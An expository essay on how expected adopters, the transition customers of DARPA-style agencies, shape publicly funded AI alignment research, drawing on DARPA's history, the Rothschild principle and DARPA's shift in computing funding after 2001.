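# Who Uses Publicly Funded AI Alignment Research, and How Its Users Shape It

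## What a transition customer is and who could use alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, and on detecting when they do not. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), do much of it. Governments also fund some, partly through research agencies that follow a model from the US military. These agencies seldom use the results themselves, so another organization has to adopt them. The prospect of that organization's interest can influence the research long before there are any results.

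### Two agencies and the ARPA model

The model comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the US government created in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. DARPA is part of the Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025. Its stated mission is to create and prevent technological surprise for national security. Its budget is $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. According to *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham, 2019), Congress added "Defense" to the agency's name in 1972 and removed it in 1993, when policy favored technologies with both civilian and military uses. The word was restored in 1996.

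Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a civilian counterpart to DARPA. PoliticsHome's *Thinking allowed* dates it to January 2023. The encyclopedia entry *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* puts its budget at about £800 million for the first five years and at least £1 billion for 2025 to 2029. The UK government's founding policy statement, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), adopted most of DARPA's methods but did not assign the agency a department as its customer.

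Both agencies rely on program managers (ARIA says "programme directors"), experts who join temporarily to design and run a research program. DARPA employs about a hundred at a time, usually for three to five years each, and roughly a quarter leave every year. The manager writes the program's scope, technical objectives, measures of progress and budget, and has only two layers of management above them. A typical program lasts three to five years and spends tens of millions of dollars on outside teams, often several trying rival approaches. DARPA has no laboratories of its own, and the UK government expected ARIA to do little research in-house. Managers who don't have a laboratory to keep busy can stop a failing project and spend the money elsewhere.

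Bonvillian and colleagues attribute DARPA's success partly to having customers close by who understand technology and have a great deal of money to spend on it. Accounts of that success tend to credit light bureaucracy, tolerance of failure and talented managers. CIIP, an innovation policy group at Cambridge, regards these as useful but only part of the explanation.

### Transition and customer pull

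DARPA normally stops at a proof of concept, so someone else must turn the result into working equipment. The agency calls this step technology transition. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, defines it as the movement of new technologies from research to military users. Many possible users of alignment research are civilian, so transition here means the handover of a research result to an organization that will pay to develop, field or use it. The transition customer is the organization expected to take over an agency's results, which for DARPA is usually a military service.

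The word "customer" is slightly misleading, because a transition customer often pays nothing for the research itself. It pays afterwards, and it can refuse to adopt the result. According to Bonvillian and colleagues, senior defense officials had to push the Air Force into adopting both stealth aircraft and drones. DARPA ran a seismic network for detecting Soviet nuclear tests for about twenty years before the Air Force took it over. Often the result is too immature to adopt. Engineers grade maturity by technology readiness level, from 1 (basic principle observed) to 9 (proven in use), and research agencies tend to stop partway up the scale. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) quotes GAO's explanation that buyers may want more maturity than research organizations will fund, which leaves technologies stranded in what people in the field call the valley of death.

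Customer pull is the influence an expected adopter has on which research is chosen, how it is measured and when it stops. It does not require an order from anyone. DARPA managers plan programs around a list of questions written by George Heilmeier, the agency's director in the mid-1970s, including "Who cares?" A manager who can answer with the name of a military service presumably gets approval more easily. GAO examined ten DARPA programs and found that demand for the technology, generally visible at the outset, was among the most important factors in successful transition. This is indirect evidence of pull, because GAO studied what helped programs reach users, so its findings are little help in understanding which proposals managers never made. The sample is also small.

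Two things work against any one customer's influence over DARPA's research. First, GAO complained that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority, and the Pentagon declined GAO's advice to assess transition plans at every program's regular reviews. Second, DARPA has a broad range of military customers, while most of the services' own buying organizations serve only one or two groups of users, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Transitioning DARPA Technology*.

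### Rothschild's customer and contractor

The classic argument for letting the customer decide comes from Lord Rothschild, head of the British government's Central Policy Review Staff, who reported in 1971 on how to manage publicly funded science. He argued that applied research needs a customer and a contractor. *Freedom and need* (Shergold and Grant, 2008) quotes his rule: "The customer says what he wants", the contractor does it if it can, and the customer pays. Government departments would be the customers, and the research councils, which had until then set their own priorities, would be contractors. Rothschild thought that scientists, however distinguished, were less qualified to judge the nation's needs than the people responsible for meeting them.

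He meant to enforce the rule by changing who controlled the research money. Dixon (1971), writing in *The Spectator* during the row that followed, reported that £14.5 million of the Agricultural Research Council's £18.7 million a year would pass through the Ministry of Agriculture. The council would have to earn that money back through contracts that it could not refuse without good reason. The Medical Research Council stood to lose direct control of about a quarter of its budget.

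The main objection was that discovery depends on scientists' freedom to follow hunches, and that a department cannot commission a discovery nobody yet knows how to make. Dixon agreed with Rothschild that departments were better placed to define some practical problems, but doubted that Whitehall could obtain the secret of cancer by inviting bids for it. In a notice for a lecture on the affair, the Royal Society (2013) says it had found the proposal wholly unreasonable.

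An older objection applies more directly to safety research. In 1919 Christopher Addison, then helping to plan a Ministry of Health, warned that an energetic minister would be tempted to make sure scientists' conclusions did not require him to change his policy. Addison was as worried about ministers influencing findings as about their choosing topics. An AI developer that pays for research into whether its own models deceive people is in roughly the same position as that minister.

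The government adopted most of Rothschild's plan in 1972, but the plan failed in health research. The health department had too few staff with research experience to commission much, so it gave the Medical Research Council broad contracts that let the council continue its existing program. The council got its money back in 1981. Shergold and Grant attribute the failure largely to the department's lack of capacity. Davies (2018), in *Rothschild reversed*, finds that kind of explanation only partly convincing and stresses the role of senior medical administrators who acted together and yielded control to the council. On either account, the department held the budget for years but had little influence over the research, so holding the budget is weak evidence that a customer is in charge.

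### Where a customer acts, and how research drifts

A customer can act when an agency chooses topics, when it sets milestones and measures, and at the handover.

The customer makes clear which topics it wants studied before a program exists. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), the transcript of a May 2026 hearing, shows what the Pentagon currently wants. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, described his task as delivering "battlefield-ready technology". He had cut a list of fourteen critical technology areas to six, including applied AI, and now oversaw DARPA and several other innovation offices. An Army official told the same senators that his service had reduced basic research in its 2027 request and wanted to validate "the demand signal" before investing on a large scale. These priorities don't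 dictate what a DARPA program manager proposes, but Bonvillian and colleagues argue that an agency of this type needs real independence to resist pressure toward short-term, incremental projects. Such pressure would clearly threaten alignment work with no fielding date.

Milestones and measures attract less attention but may matter more. Defense One's *GAO* (2015) lists, among the factors behind successful transitions, collaboration between researchers and the eventual users, and clearly defined technical goals. Both are sensible, and both give the customer a way to influence the research. For example, two programs might both work on detecting hidden behavior in language models. One scores a tool by the share of planted faults it finds. The other also requires the tool to run on a laptop in a moving vehicle, so its researchers will spend much of their time on speed and memory.

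By the time of the handover, the research is done, but the customer still influences whether it becomes secret, whether the code works only on the customer's systems, and who else gets a copy. The handover can also affect later research. DARPA often follows a successful program with another in the same field, so if its leaders count adoption as success, whoever adopted the last result influences the next topic.

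A customer's pull does no harm when the customer wants what the program set out to find, but it may otherwise shift the work toward capability or defense. Drift toward capability is a shift toward work chosen for making AI more useful or powerful rather than for making it safer. Suppose an agency funds research on getting AI agents to do what their users mean. A developer adopts the part that helps agents finish longer jobs but not the part that catches them hiding mistakes, and the next grant pays only for work on longer jobs. Drift toward defense is a shift toward work chosen because it serves military or intelligence missions. For example, a program on protecting image-recognition software from attempts to fool it might begin with medical scans and road signs but end up studying only aerial photographs of tanks because the army was its only customer.

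Both definitions depend on why someone chose the work, which outsiders can rarely observe. One result may also serve several purposes. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers, which alignment researchers helped develop, also made chatbots much easier to sell. The practical test is to compare a program's original research goals with what its researchers were measuring by the end.

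### Outputs and their possible users

Alignment research produces training methods that change how a model behaves, tests and evaluations that measure that behavior, interpretability tools that trace what happens inside a model, formal mathematical proofs that a system meets a written specification, theory, and technical standards. Tests and proofs supply assurance, meaning evidence that a system will behave as required. Each cell below lists what the user gains, then, after a semicolon, what the user gives up in money, effort or delay. The entries are judgments about incentives, not measurements of demand.

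| Output | AI developers | Security agencies | Regulators and auditors | Civilian buyers | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Models that customers trust; computing time and engineers | Models that keep to military rules; retraining, and access to a supplier's model | A picture of what good practice looks like; expert staff | More dependable products; a share of the price | Methods to improve on; computing time to repeat the work |
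| Tests and evaluations | Warning of faults before release; delay, and bad publicity after a failure | Grounds for rejecting a supplier's model; secure test sites and secret test cases | Evidence for enforcing rules; testers and access to models | A way to compare products; testing fees | A common yardstick; upkeep as models outgrow it |
| Interpretability tools | The cause of a fault, not just its symptoms; fresh work on each new model | Signs of tampering in a purchased model; access to its internals | Evidence that does not rest on a model's own answers; specialists and legal access | Possible explanations of disputed decisions; outside consultants | An instrument for studying models; computing time and open models |
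| Formal proofs | Near-certainty about small, critical components; exact specifications and limits on design | Assurance for aircraft, weapons and networks; slower upgrades | Certificates that a computer can check; agreement on what to specify | Assurance for hospital or power systems; a higher purchase price | Reusable proofs and software; maintenance |
| Theory | Possible warning about future systems; staff time with no product in return | Little at present; a long wait | Reasons for setting a threshold; expert advice | Nothing direct; nothing | Concepts and open problems; their own time |
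| Standards | One set of requirements in place of many; compliance work | Text to cite in contracts; staff for drafting committees | Text to cite in rules; some dependence on industry's drafters | A ready-made contract clause; certification costs in the price | Settled terms and measures; unpaid committee work |

Developers have the most immediate use for training methods and own the computers to apply them. That makes them the natural customer, and the most likely source of drift toward capability research. Security agencies have stronger reasons than most to pay for tests and proofs, partly because they now buy so much from developers. Michael told the senators that his department had signed agreements with virtually all the leading AI model companies to put their systems on classified networks. The department will need ways to check these systems because it did not build them.

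Theory has no obvious paying user, since the other researchers who want it live on grants themselves. Standards help nearly everyone a little, so each beneficiary can wait for someone else to pay for drafting them. Tests are awkward to fund when a bad result could stop a sale, because the developer has the money but also a reason not to run them, while an auditor who wants to run them needs both money and access. There can be buyers for proofs about small pieces of software, but not, for now, for a proof that a large general model is safe, because nobody can define "safe" precisely enough to prove it.

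Rothschild saw part of this problem and wanted the price of commissioned work to include a surcharge for research no customer had ordered. The departments did not have to pay it, and Shergold and Grant report that the councils had trouble raising the money.

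## How DARPA's research reaches the military services

Rothschild wanted customers to control the funding for applied research before the work began. But Congress funds DARPA's programs, so the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps have little formal power over the research while it is under way. They can refuse the results, but it is harder to establish how much that influences what DARPA chooses to fund.

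### From program start to a service's budget

A program manager proposes a program and may already have tested the idea with a small "seed" program. Senior DARPA officials approve or reject the proposal, and the military services have no vote. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies quotes Roy Johnson, the agency's first director, who argued in 1958 that research that had to wait for a stated military requirement was by definition no longer research.

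The services still influence what DARPA works on, partly through its staff. In the late 1980s, people from an Army night-vision laboratory joined DARPA as program managers and continued the laboratory's work on infrared sensors that need no cooling. The services also tell DARPA what they need. The Air Force, for example, wanted a faster way to plan the loading of its transport aircraft, and DARPA's software cut the job from six days to two hours for missions to Bosnia. According to *The DARPA Model*, the agency picks and judges projects partly by whether they could meet a defense need, which gives the services ample opportunity to explain their needs.

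Some of the demand for DARPA's research comes from officials above the services. According to Bonvillian and colleagues, DARPA turned to stealth, precision weapons and drones in the 1970s because President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted alternatives to using nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union. The services had not asked for most of these technologies and had to be persuaded to adopt some of them.

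Once DARPA's leaders approve a program, the program manager hires outside teams. A military service may help by placing the contracts, sending officers to join DARPA's staff, or lending a unit to test prototypes. Havelock and Bushnell, who reviewed DARPA's technology transfer in 1985, thought these were good ways to involve the services. These arrangements also give a service regular chances to say what it would prefer.

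The customer's equipment starts to determine the work during testing. DARPA spent nearly $200 million over more than fifteen years on superconductors that work at relatively high temperatures. Early development took 10% to 20% of the money, and the rest paid for checking that the material would fit and function in particular military uses. What researchers have to demonstrate can also depend on a service's doubts. The Marine Corps suspected that DARPA's add-on armor tiles would fall off in combat. The Marines were convinced after a crew accidentally drove a tiled vehicle off the edge of a gully during an exercise, which badly damaged the vehicle but dislodged none of the tiles.

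Even then, the purchase went ahead only because a member of Congress had put money for better armor into the budget. The services plan their spending about five years ahead, so there may be no money set aside for a result that arrives early, late or unexpectedly. Officials who buy equipment receive money for one or two years at a time and must return whatever they don't spend to the Treasury, so they can't save it for a promising technology that needs another three years.

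SPEAKeasy, a radio that used software to replace several separate sets, nearly failed at this stage. The Air Force's Rome Laboratory paid for the early work, the Air Force and the Army both asked for the project to continue, and DARPA took over management in 1991. The technology exceeded expectations in a military exercise in April 1996. Six months later, a new DARPA director decided that the agency should leave the field and withdrew the program's last thirty months of funding. Both services then hesitated, because the Army had not planned any funding for the radio and the Air Force wanted a product rather than a technology.

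A chance conversation saved the radio program. At a retirement ceremony, its manager described the radio to an official from the defense secretary's office, who set up a working group. By late 1997 the Pentagon had in effect ordered all the services to build the technology into their communications systems. The Navy, which had never contributed money, was the first to use it. A service can request a technology while spending almost nothing, so a request at the start of a program is a poor predictor of who will pay at the end.

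Adoption also depends on how much money is available for new equipment. In fiscal 1983 the Pentagon's procurement budget was two and a half times its budget for research, development and testing. By 1997 the two were almost equal. Researchers were producing roughly as many technologies to adopt as before, but the services were building fewer new systems to put them in. Les Aspin, defense secretary early in the Clinton administration, suggested developing technology anyway and shelving it until there was money to buy it. DARPA had no good way to do this, because the program manager had usually left by the time money was available and nobody else had the job of finding a buyer.

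One DARPA program that the services did not adopt used synthetic diamond to cool electronics. It cut the price of the material from $1,000 a carat to less than $1, but the services would have had to redesign existing systems to use it, and overheating was not a critical problem for them. After they declined, American companies lost the market. The services sometimes had good reason to be cautious, though. The cost of an Army anti-tank weapon that drew on DARPA's work rose 88% and its schedule slipped 62%, and GAO blamed much of this on immature technology.

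### Three paths out of DARPA

The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies made the fullest attempt to count the DARPA products that reached the military services, in a 2001 study. DARPA commissioned the study, and one of the agency's program managers contributed ideas and information. The institute listed 124 unclassified products that had reached the services in DARPA's first forty years, and estimated about twenty more classified ones. For the roughly fifty products of the 1990s, it also identified which organization took over from DARPA.

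| Path | Share of 1990s products | Who pays after DARPA | Example | Average impact, as the institute rated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to service acquisition, the organizations that buy and field equipment | About 60% | The service's buying organization | Javelin anti-tank missile | Middle |
| Through industry | About 30% | A company, then the service | Optical modules for gyroscopes in armored vehicles | Highest |
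| Through a service laboratory | About 10% | The service's research budget, then its buying organization | SPEAKeasy | Lowest |

Even on the direct path, the customer often did not get what it ordered. The Javelin grew out of a DARPA concept that answered an Army need and involved the Army early. But the Army included at least two customers, and they disagreed. Its own missile command favored a competing design, and DARPA's concept won only after a shoot-off between the two.

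The M16 rifle met more resistance. The Army's chief of staff rejected the M16's prototype, the AR-15, in favor of a heavier rifle. DARPA spent about $500,000 on a thousand AR-15s and sent them to Vietnam for combat testing. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, stopped production of the Army's preferred weapon and used the money to buy AR-15s. DARPA, which had not designed the rifle, contributed evidence that the Army did not want, and it had a patron in McNamara who was senior enough to act on it.

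On the industrial path, commercial demand can influence a product more than military demand does. Lucent developed its optical modules in a program it co-funded with DARPA, and aimed them at fiber-optic connections for homes because the military alone would not buy enough to make them affordable. By 1996 it had signed a $6 billion contract with the Japanese company NTT, and the Army got gyroscopes that cost about $400 less per vehicle. The uncooled infrared sensors had a similar history. Military demand inspired them, but after the Cold War it was too weak to keep companies investing until DARPA helped to open a civilian market. Products on this path were also the most mature when they left DARPA, probably because the companies wanted to sell them quickly. An agency that relies on AI developers to adopt alignment research would be on much the same path, and should expect the developers' markets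 to influence which results the developers finish.

### Success rates and what they leave out

A list of adopted products omits everything that failed, so it can't show how often programs succeed. To find the success rate, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies identified eighteen DARPA programs that began in or around fiscal 1991 and followed each to its end. Twelve of them (67%) had handed over a product by 2001, far more than the 18% to 25% that the institute expected from data on commercial product development.

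The mix of programs is part of the explanation. Five of the eighteen existed to get a technology into equipment already in service, and four of them succeeded. Another four were consortia, in which companies shared the costs, and three succeeded. Of the nine ordinary programs, five succeeded. The definition of success was also generous, since it included adoption into a major development program that might never produce anything. Bonvillian and colleagues describe one such program, the Future Combat System, which DARPA and the Army began in the late 1990s to bring robotics into ground combat. The Army was a committed customer throughout and rushed the system toward production, but the defense secretary canceled it after it had cost about $20 billion.

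The class of 1991 was also less impressive than its success rate suggests. The institute rated products from 1, for anything a service adopted, to 3, for something that dramatically changed how a service operates. Its twelve products averaged 1.33, compared with 1.52 for the 1990s as a whole. The researchers suspected that cost-sharing companies had steered the consortia toward safer projects with smaller payoffs. This is plausible, and if so, customers clearly made the research easier to adopt but less ambitious. But the ratings were the researchers' own judgments, and raising two of the twelve products by one point would almost close the gap. They had also searched harder for products from 1991 than from other years, and found twice as many as their original list contained. A harder search would tend to turn up obscure products with low ratings.

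Nearly 90% of the successful products from the 1990s had reached at least technology readiness level 6, which requires a prototype that works in realistic conditions. The figure for the 1991 programs was eleven out of twelve. The study did not record how mature the failures were, so it cannot show that maturity contributed to success. Still, most alignment research seems unlikely to reach level 6. Researchers could test a tool for detecting deception on a deployed language model, but they could not build a prototype of a theory of why models deceive people.

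The study's warning about national problems is probably more important for alignment. Solutions to these problems were generally harder to hand over than solutions for a single customer, because they tended to be expensive, slow and risky. Neil McElroy, the defense secretary who created DARPA, wanted an agency for important work that fell outside everyone else's mission, and such work will often lack an obvious buyer for the same reason. The risk that a general AI model will behave in ways its developer did not intend affects many parts of government, and none of them has an equipment budget for it.

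### Does DARPA follow its customers?

The DARPA products that the services adopted were mostly things they wanted, as we would expect if customers pull DARPA's research toward their own wishes. The Potomac researchers judged that "customer pull", meaning working directly with a customer or addressing a need it recognized, was the main motive for about 74% of the products of the 1990s. They attributed the other 26% to "technology push", in which DARPA develops its own idea and then looks for someone to take it.

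This is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose DARPA starts a hundred programs, half because a service wanted them and half on its own initiative. If the services adopt 37 of the programs they wanted and 13 of the others, then 74% of the adopted products will come from customer pull, even though DARPA showed no preference for either kind. To detect a preference, researchers would need to classify every program at its start, including those that later failed.

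Of the eighteen programs from 1991, six had not handed anything over by 2001, and three of those six had attracted little or no interest from the services. This fits the idea that demand helps a program succeed. But the same three also lacked a clear objective and a transition plan, and either gap could have caused them to fail. DARPA had funded them anyway, so interest from the services was evidently not a condition of approval in 1991.

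GAO's more recent study, in 2015, drew a smaller sample from a larger population, the 150 programs DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014. GAO could not calculate how many had reached users because DARPA defined transition inconsistently. For example, Nextgov reports that DARPA counted a project on keeping barnacles and algae off ships as a transition because it had gone on to further development, while GAO counted it as a failure because its funding had ended.

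GAO instead examined a random sample of ten programs. Of its four success factors, demand gets most of the attention, but a link to a field in which DARPA had a sustained interest ranked alongside it, and both were generally visible when a program started. Sustained interest may matter because an agency that keeps returning to a subject for fifteen years can presumably wait for a customer to appear or create one.

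Ten programs are too few to show how common any of this is. If eight of the ten had a likely buyer at the start, the share among all 150 could plausibly be anywhere from under half to nearly all. The ten were chosen at random, but only from programs that DARPA had successfully completed, so the sample could not include one that the agency abandoned partway because its customer lost interest.

GAO complained that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority, which seems hard to reconcile with the agency being dominated by its customers. Inside Defense quotes GAO as saying that DARPA "does not fully subscribe" to the idea of transition as a natural extension of innovation. DARPA gave its program managers little training in transition and stayed out of most of the Pentagon's schemes for encouraging it, saying that their requirements did not fit programs lasting three to five years.

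Both findings can be true because they concern different decisions. DARPA's managers start projects mainly because they would be major advances if they worked, while the services adopt results mainly because they need them. The services' demand can therefore explain most of the successes but little of what DARPA chooses to fund. Demand may also affect managers differently, since the agency's leaders left transition largely to them. A manager who came from a service laboratory probably knows who will want the result, while one on loan from a university may not.

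The Pentagon replied that transition was a "key focus" and that GAO had mischaracterized some of DARPA's processes. In 2016 it told GAO that DARPA's director already took part in discussions about transition, from a program's first briefing through its milestone reviews. In 2013 DARPA gave one of its offices the job of helping managers with transition, and by 2018 it had moved this work to a "Warfighter Engagement Team" that reported directly to the agency's director and deputy. The department was defending DARPA against the charge that it neglected its customers, but if its account is right, military users are heard early enough to influence what DARPA funds, and customer pull is stronger than GAO's criticism implies.

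GAO had recommended regular assessments of transition plans, more training for managers, and wider release of technical data from completed programs. It eventually closed all three as not implemented. By refusing the first two, the Pentagon protected DARPA's managers from some pressure to please a customer. Refusing the third was harder to justify, because publishing data is one of the few ways to find users whom nobody had in mind at the start.

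### Recent practice

DARPA still has to persuade the military to use its results. Albon (2025), in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*, reported that the agency was pushing for wider military adoption of resilient software tools it had developed in recent years. Formal methods are techniques for producing formal proofs about software. If the services had dictated DARPA's software research, the agency presumably would not have needed to campaign for them to adopt the results.

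The Pentagon office that oversees DARPA has limited influence over the services too. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) found that the office generally ran its programs in line with its legal authority but had difficulty overseeing the military departments' own technology efforts. That difficulty affects DARPA, which has often relied on senior officials to overcome a service's reluctance, as McNamara did with the rifle. An official who cannot easily direct what the services develop has more reason to favor research they already want. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gives priority to battlefield-ready technology, which suggests that DARPA faces growing pressure to favor what the services want.

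Such pressure has affected the agency before. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, concluded in 1999 that too many of DARPA's programs since the 1991 Gulf War had aimed at near-term demonstrations and too few at high-risk research. It advised the agency not to require a service's endorsement or money at the start of a program, because ambitious projects were unlikely to get either. Because the board examined what DARPA chose to fund rather than what the services later adopted, its criticism is better evidence of customer pull than any count of successful transitions. However, the criticism is the advisers' judgment and doesn't compare spending before and after the war. The fall in DARPA's funding of university computing research after 2001 allows a more direct test.

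## DARPA's computing research after 2001

Tony Tether became DARPA's director in June 2001, and within two years the United States was at war in Afghanistan and Iraq. DARPA's temporary program managers still hired outside teams, and the services still had no vote on what to fund, but the military now urgently wanted useful equipment. If customer pull matters, it should have affected DARPA's research in these years. Computing is a good place to look for that effect, because university computer scientists had relied on DARPA since the 1960s and noticed when its funding shifted.

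### The shift in funding

DARPA spent $546 million on computer science in fiscal 2001 and $583 million in 2004. The amount going to universities fell every year over that period, from $214 million to $123 million, and their share fell from 39% to 21%. *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005), the House Committee on Science's record of a May 2005 hearing, reproduces these figures from DARPA. *Computing Research Gains Congressional Focus* (Harsha, 2005) reports that researchers had complained since 2001 but had only anecdotes as evidence until the Senate Armed Services Committee asked DARPA for the numbers.

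The figures are rough. DARPA does not budget by academic discipline, so its staff went through more than 400 projects and picked out those in which computer science was a significant ingredient. They counted only the universities that held a contract themselves. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported that with subcontracts and classified work included, university funding fell 25%, from $215 million in 2002 to $161 million in 2004, compared with 41% on the narrower count. Subcontracts and classified work therefore account for about a third of the apparent loss in those two years. Stephen Keckler, a chip designer at the University of Texas whom DARPA was funding at the time, thought that subcontractors ended up doing more confined and less creative research.

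The decline may also have started before Tether arrived. DARPA's share of funding at leading computer science departments roughly halved between 1999 and 2004. DARPA could not supply university figures for the years before 2001, so it is unclear how much of that fall came before the wars.

### Reviews, secrecy and military needs

Researchers objected to DARPA's new terms as well as to the cuts. The agency now decided every 12 to 18 months whether to continue a project, based on whether it had met agreed targets. William Wulf, president of the National Academy of Engineering, had received DARPA money in the 1970s and early 1980s, and recalled that the agency had been willing to wait five or ten years for results. Tether compared the reviews to university exams and said there was no sense in paying for a project's second step if the first had failed. The reviews favored work that could show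 progress within about a year, though they did not require it to be military.

DARPA's demands for secrecy had a more obvious military purpose. The agency had paid several universities to develop software for networks of small sensors that might one day track enemy tanks. In a New York Times article that the House Committee on Science reprinted, Deborah Estrin of UCLA said that DARPA had asked her group to remove public links to its software. The contract had specified an open-source license. Edward Lee of Berkeley agreed not to publish a final report but told officials that the data were already widely available.

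DARPA replied that the universities' research remained unclassified, but said it would protect their source code and the military applications. It also said that universities had received $26.1 million from the program rather than the planned $18.8 million. The customer's influence showed at the handover, when the research had succeeded, the military wanted it, and DARPA tried to limit who else could have it. University funding figures alone would make the program look like a gain for universities.

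Some grants also barred graduate students who were not American citizens. Leonard Kleinrock, who helped develop the internet's predecessor, turned down DARPA's support for that reason. The growth in secret work may have been limited to computing, however. The Defense Tech blog's *DARPA Comes Down to Earth* (2005) quotes a congressional source as saying that DARPA's overall proposed classified budget had shrunk by more than a third.

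DARPA was fairly open about its closer ties to the military. It added the slogan "Bridging the Gap" to its logo, referring to the gap between discoveries and their military use. A spokeswoman said the agency was right to focus more on "quick reaction" projects, given terrorism and the demands on troops in Iraq. Tether insisted that these projects were additional to DARPA's usual research and cost little, because the agency had paid for most of the underlying technology in the 1990s. A scientist who ran a large Defense Department research program told IEEE Spectrum anonymously that generals were pressing Tether for things they could use immediately. The same scientist also said that the administration regarded academics as too liberal. If that was true, military demand did not cause all of the decline.

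### The May 2005 hearing

Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, opened the hearing by saying that long-range computing research no longer received enough federal funding. Tether denied that DARPA had decided to divert any money. The agency was giving universities about $450 million a year across all subjects, and funding at individual universities mostly varied around a constant level. Its budget for basic research had risen from $54.9 million in 1999 to $169.9 million in 2005. Tether attributed computer science's losses to the growth of multidisciplinary projects, in which it shared the money with other fields.

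Harsha noticed that this was not the explanation DARPA had given the Senate, and it also doesn't fit the main figures. If computer science had lost money to other disciplines, DARPA's total spending on it should have fallen too. That spending rose, so within computing the money must have moved from universities to other organizations. Tether was probably right, though, that DARPA had not turned against universities in general.

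His better answer to the charge of short-term thinking was that DARPA was spending heavily on "cognitive computing", which aimed to build computers that learn from their users. Nobody expected results soon. He also complained that his critics never named a specific problem going unsolved for lack of DARPA's money.

Wulf argued that the harm from neglecting long-term research is hard to identify because it consists of inventions that never get made. He estimated that ideas take about fifteen years to get from the laboratory to a product, so industry can keep developing products from earlier research for years after funding stops. He said that during the Vietnam War, DARPA kept supporting "crazy ideas" such as computer networking. Thomson Leighton, an MIT mathematician, had co-founded Akamai, an internet company that grew out of DARPA-sponsored academic research. He thought the company's technology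 was unlikely to have been developed under the agency's current practices. No one can check that claim, though Leighton knew the technology's history well.

The sharpest disagreement was about computer security. Tether said that two weeks earlier DARPA had released a strengthened version of the 2003 internet worm Slammer on a test network and stopped it. He said DARPA was keeping the method secret until it had a version it could release without attackers finding a way around it. Leighton objected that companies, schools and people at home could not protect themselves with a defense they were not allowed to see. Wulf added that a defense that has to stay secret is probably weak. Tether's caution made sense for an agency whose customer was the military, but it meant that everyone else had to wait for the defense.

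Congressman Brad Sherman of California asked whether DARPA would fund work on preventing very capable computers from becoming self-aware and directing themselves. This was close to what is now called alignment research. Tether promised to try to have somebody do it, perhaps at a university, but called it "a little counterculture for us" to ask how not to do something. He had justified cognitive computing partly by saying it would let the military use fewer people, but he offered no military use for Sherman's idea.

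### DARPA's five reasons

DARPA had given the Senate committee five reasons for the fall in university funding. Only some of them are evidence of customer pull.

| DARPA's reason | University funding in 2001 | University funding in 2004 | Evidence of customer pull? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing moved from research to construction | $67 million | $14 million | Unclear: research programs do end, but DARPA chose what to fund next |
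| "Intelligent software" moved into military command systems | About $28 million | About $8 million | Partly: the research had matured, and the military wanted the result |
| More information security work became classified | $20 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Congress ended research on "asymmetric threats" | $11 million to $12 million | None | No |
| Classified computing programs grew | None | None | Yes, but DARPA gave no amount |

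The asymmetric threats work was part of Total Information Awareness, a surveillance program that Congress closed partly because of privacy concerns, so military customers did not cause that loss. The growth of classified programs helps explain where DARPA's money went, but universities had no share in those programs to lose.

The other four items add up to about $100 million, slightly more than the actual fall of $91 million, so universities must have gained a little elsewhere in computing. Classified security work, the clearest case of customer pull, accounts for only about $16 million. Nearly three-quarters of the $100 million comes from supercomputing and intelligent software, where DARPA said work had moved from research to development.

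Estimates of customer pull depend mostly on how one interprets those two items. Supercomputer makers such as IBM and Cray were the obvious organizations to build a supercomputer, and a program that reaches this stage has arguably succeeded. The researchers complained that DARPA did not use the opportunity to start enough new university work. Tether could cite cognitive computing as a new field, but in 2003 he had told the House Science Committee that DARPA was short of ideas rather than money in computer security. He said it relied on the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of university computer science, to supply those ideas. DARPA had once paid for much of that early research itself. A preference for projects closer to use therefore probably caused a good part of the decline, but how much can't be determined from DARPA's figures.

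### Inside one DARPA office

Erica Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (2010), the fullest study of how DARPA's program managers worked in these years, makes the change look less drastic. It covers the agency's Microsystems Technology Office from 1992 to 2008. Fuchs conducted more than fifty interviews and followed four technologies for making better computer chips, two that DARPA funded in the 1990s and two under Tether.

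In the 1990s, a DARPA manager could fund research on very little evidence. Jason Woo, a researcher at UCLA, showed one manager a chart with two data points, which suggested that adding germanium to silicon changed its electrical behavior in a useful way. The manager asked for a third point, Woo faxed it the next day, and the manager sent him a small grant. The manager also called an IBM scientist who was studying the same effect and gave him about $2 million. DARPA then required the researchers it funded to present their work to one another at workshops, although leading scientists often prefer to keep early results to themselves.

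Under Tether, the office ran a program to use light to send signals within a chip. Teams had nine months to make working devices, then two years to design and test networks of them, with measurable milestones every six months. Companies such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems led most of the teams, with universities and startups as members. MIT was the only university to lead its own project.

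But the managers did much the same things as before. They visited military bases to learn what the services needed, asked researchers for ideas, funded rival approaches and brought the teams together to compare results. Fuchs concludes that they mainly changed whom they worked with. In the 1990s they connected leading academics who might otherwise not have shared their discoveries, while under Tether they coordinated companies, with universities in supporting roles. She thinks the new approach did more than serve the military. Large companies had cut back their research laboratories, and chip-making had split among many specialized firms, so somebody had to keep the companies' long-term plans compatible.

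A project can have frequent reviews and still pursue a distant goal, and her interviews also cast doubt on the idea that all of DARPA's work had become short-term. One startup's founder worried that the agency was funding work too far ahead of the market, and an established company valued DARPA because the company itself could not plan more than six months ahead.

However, her account also shows adopters gaining control. An established computer company told her that DARPA's money was "enabling the system players to determine the direction of this technology". The companies that would later decide whether to use the research were now leading it. By contrast, the manager who funded Woo chose the direction himself, although IBM still decided whether to invest in the result.

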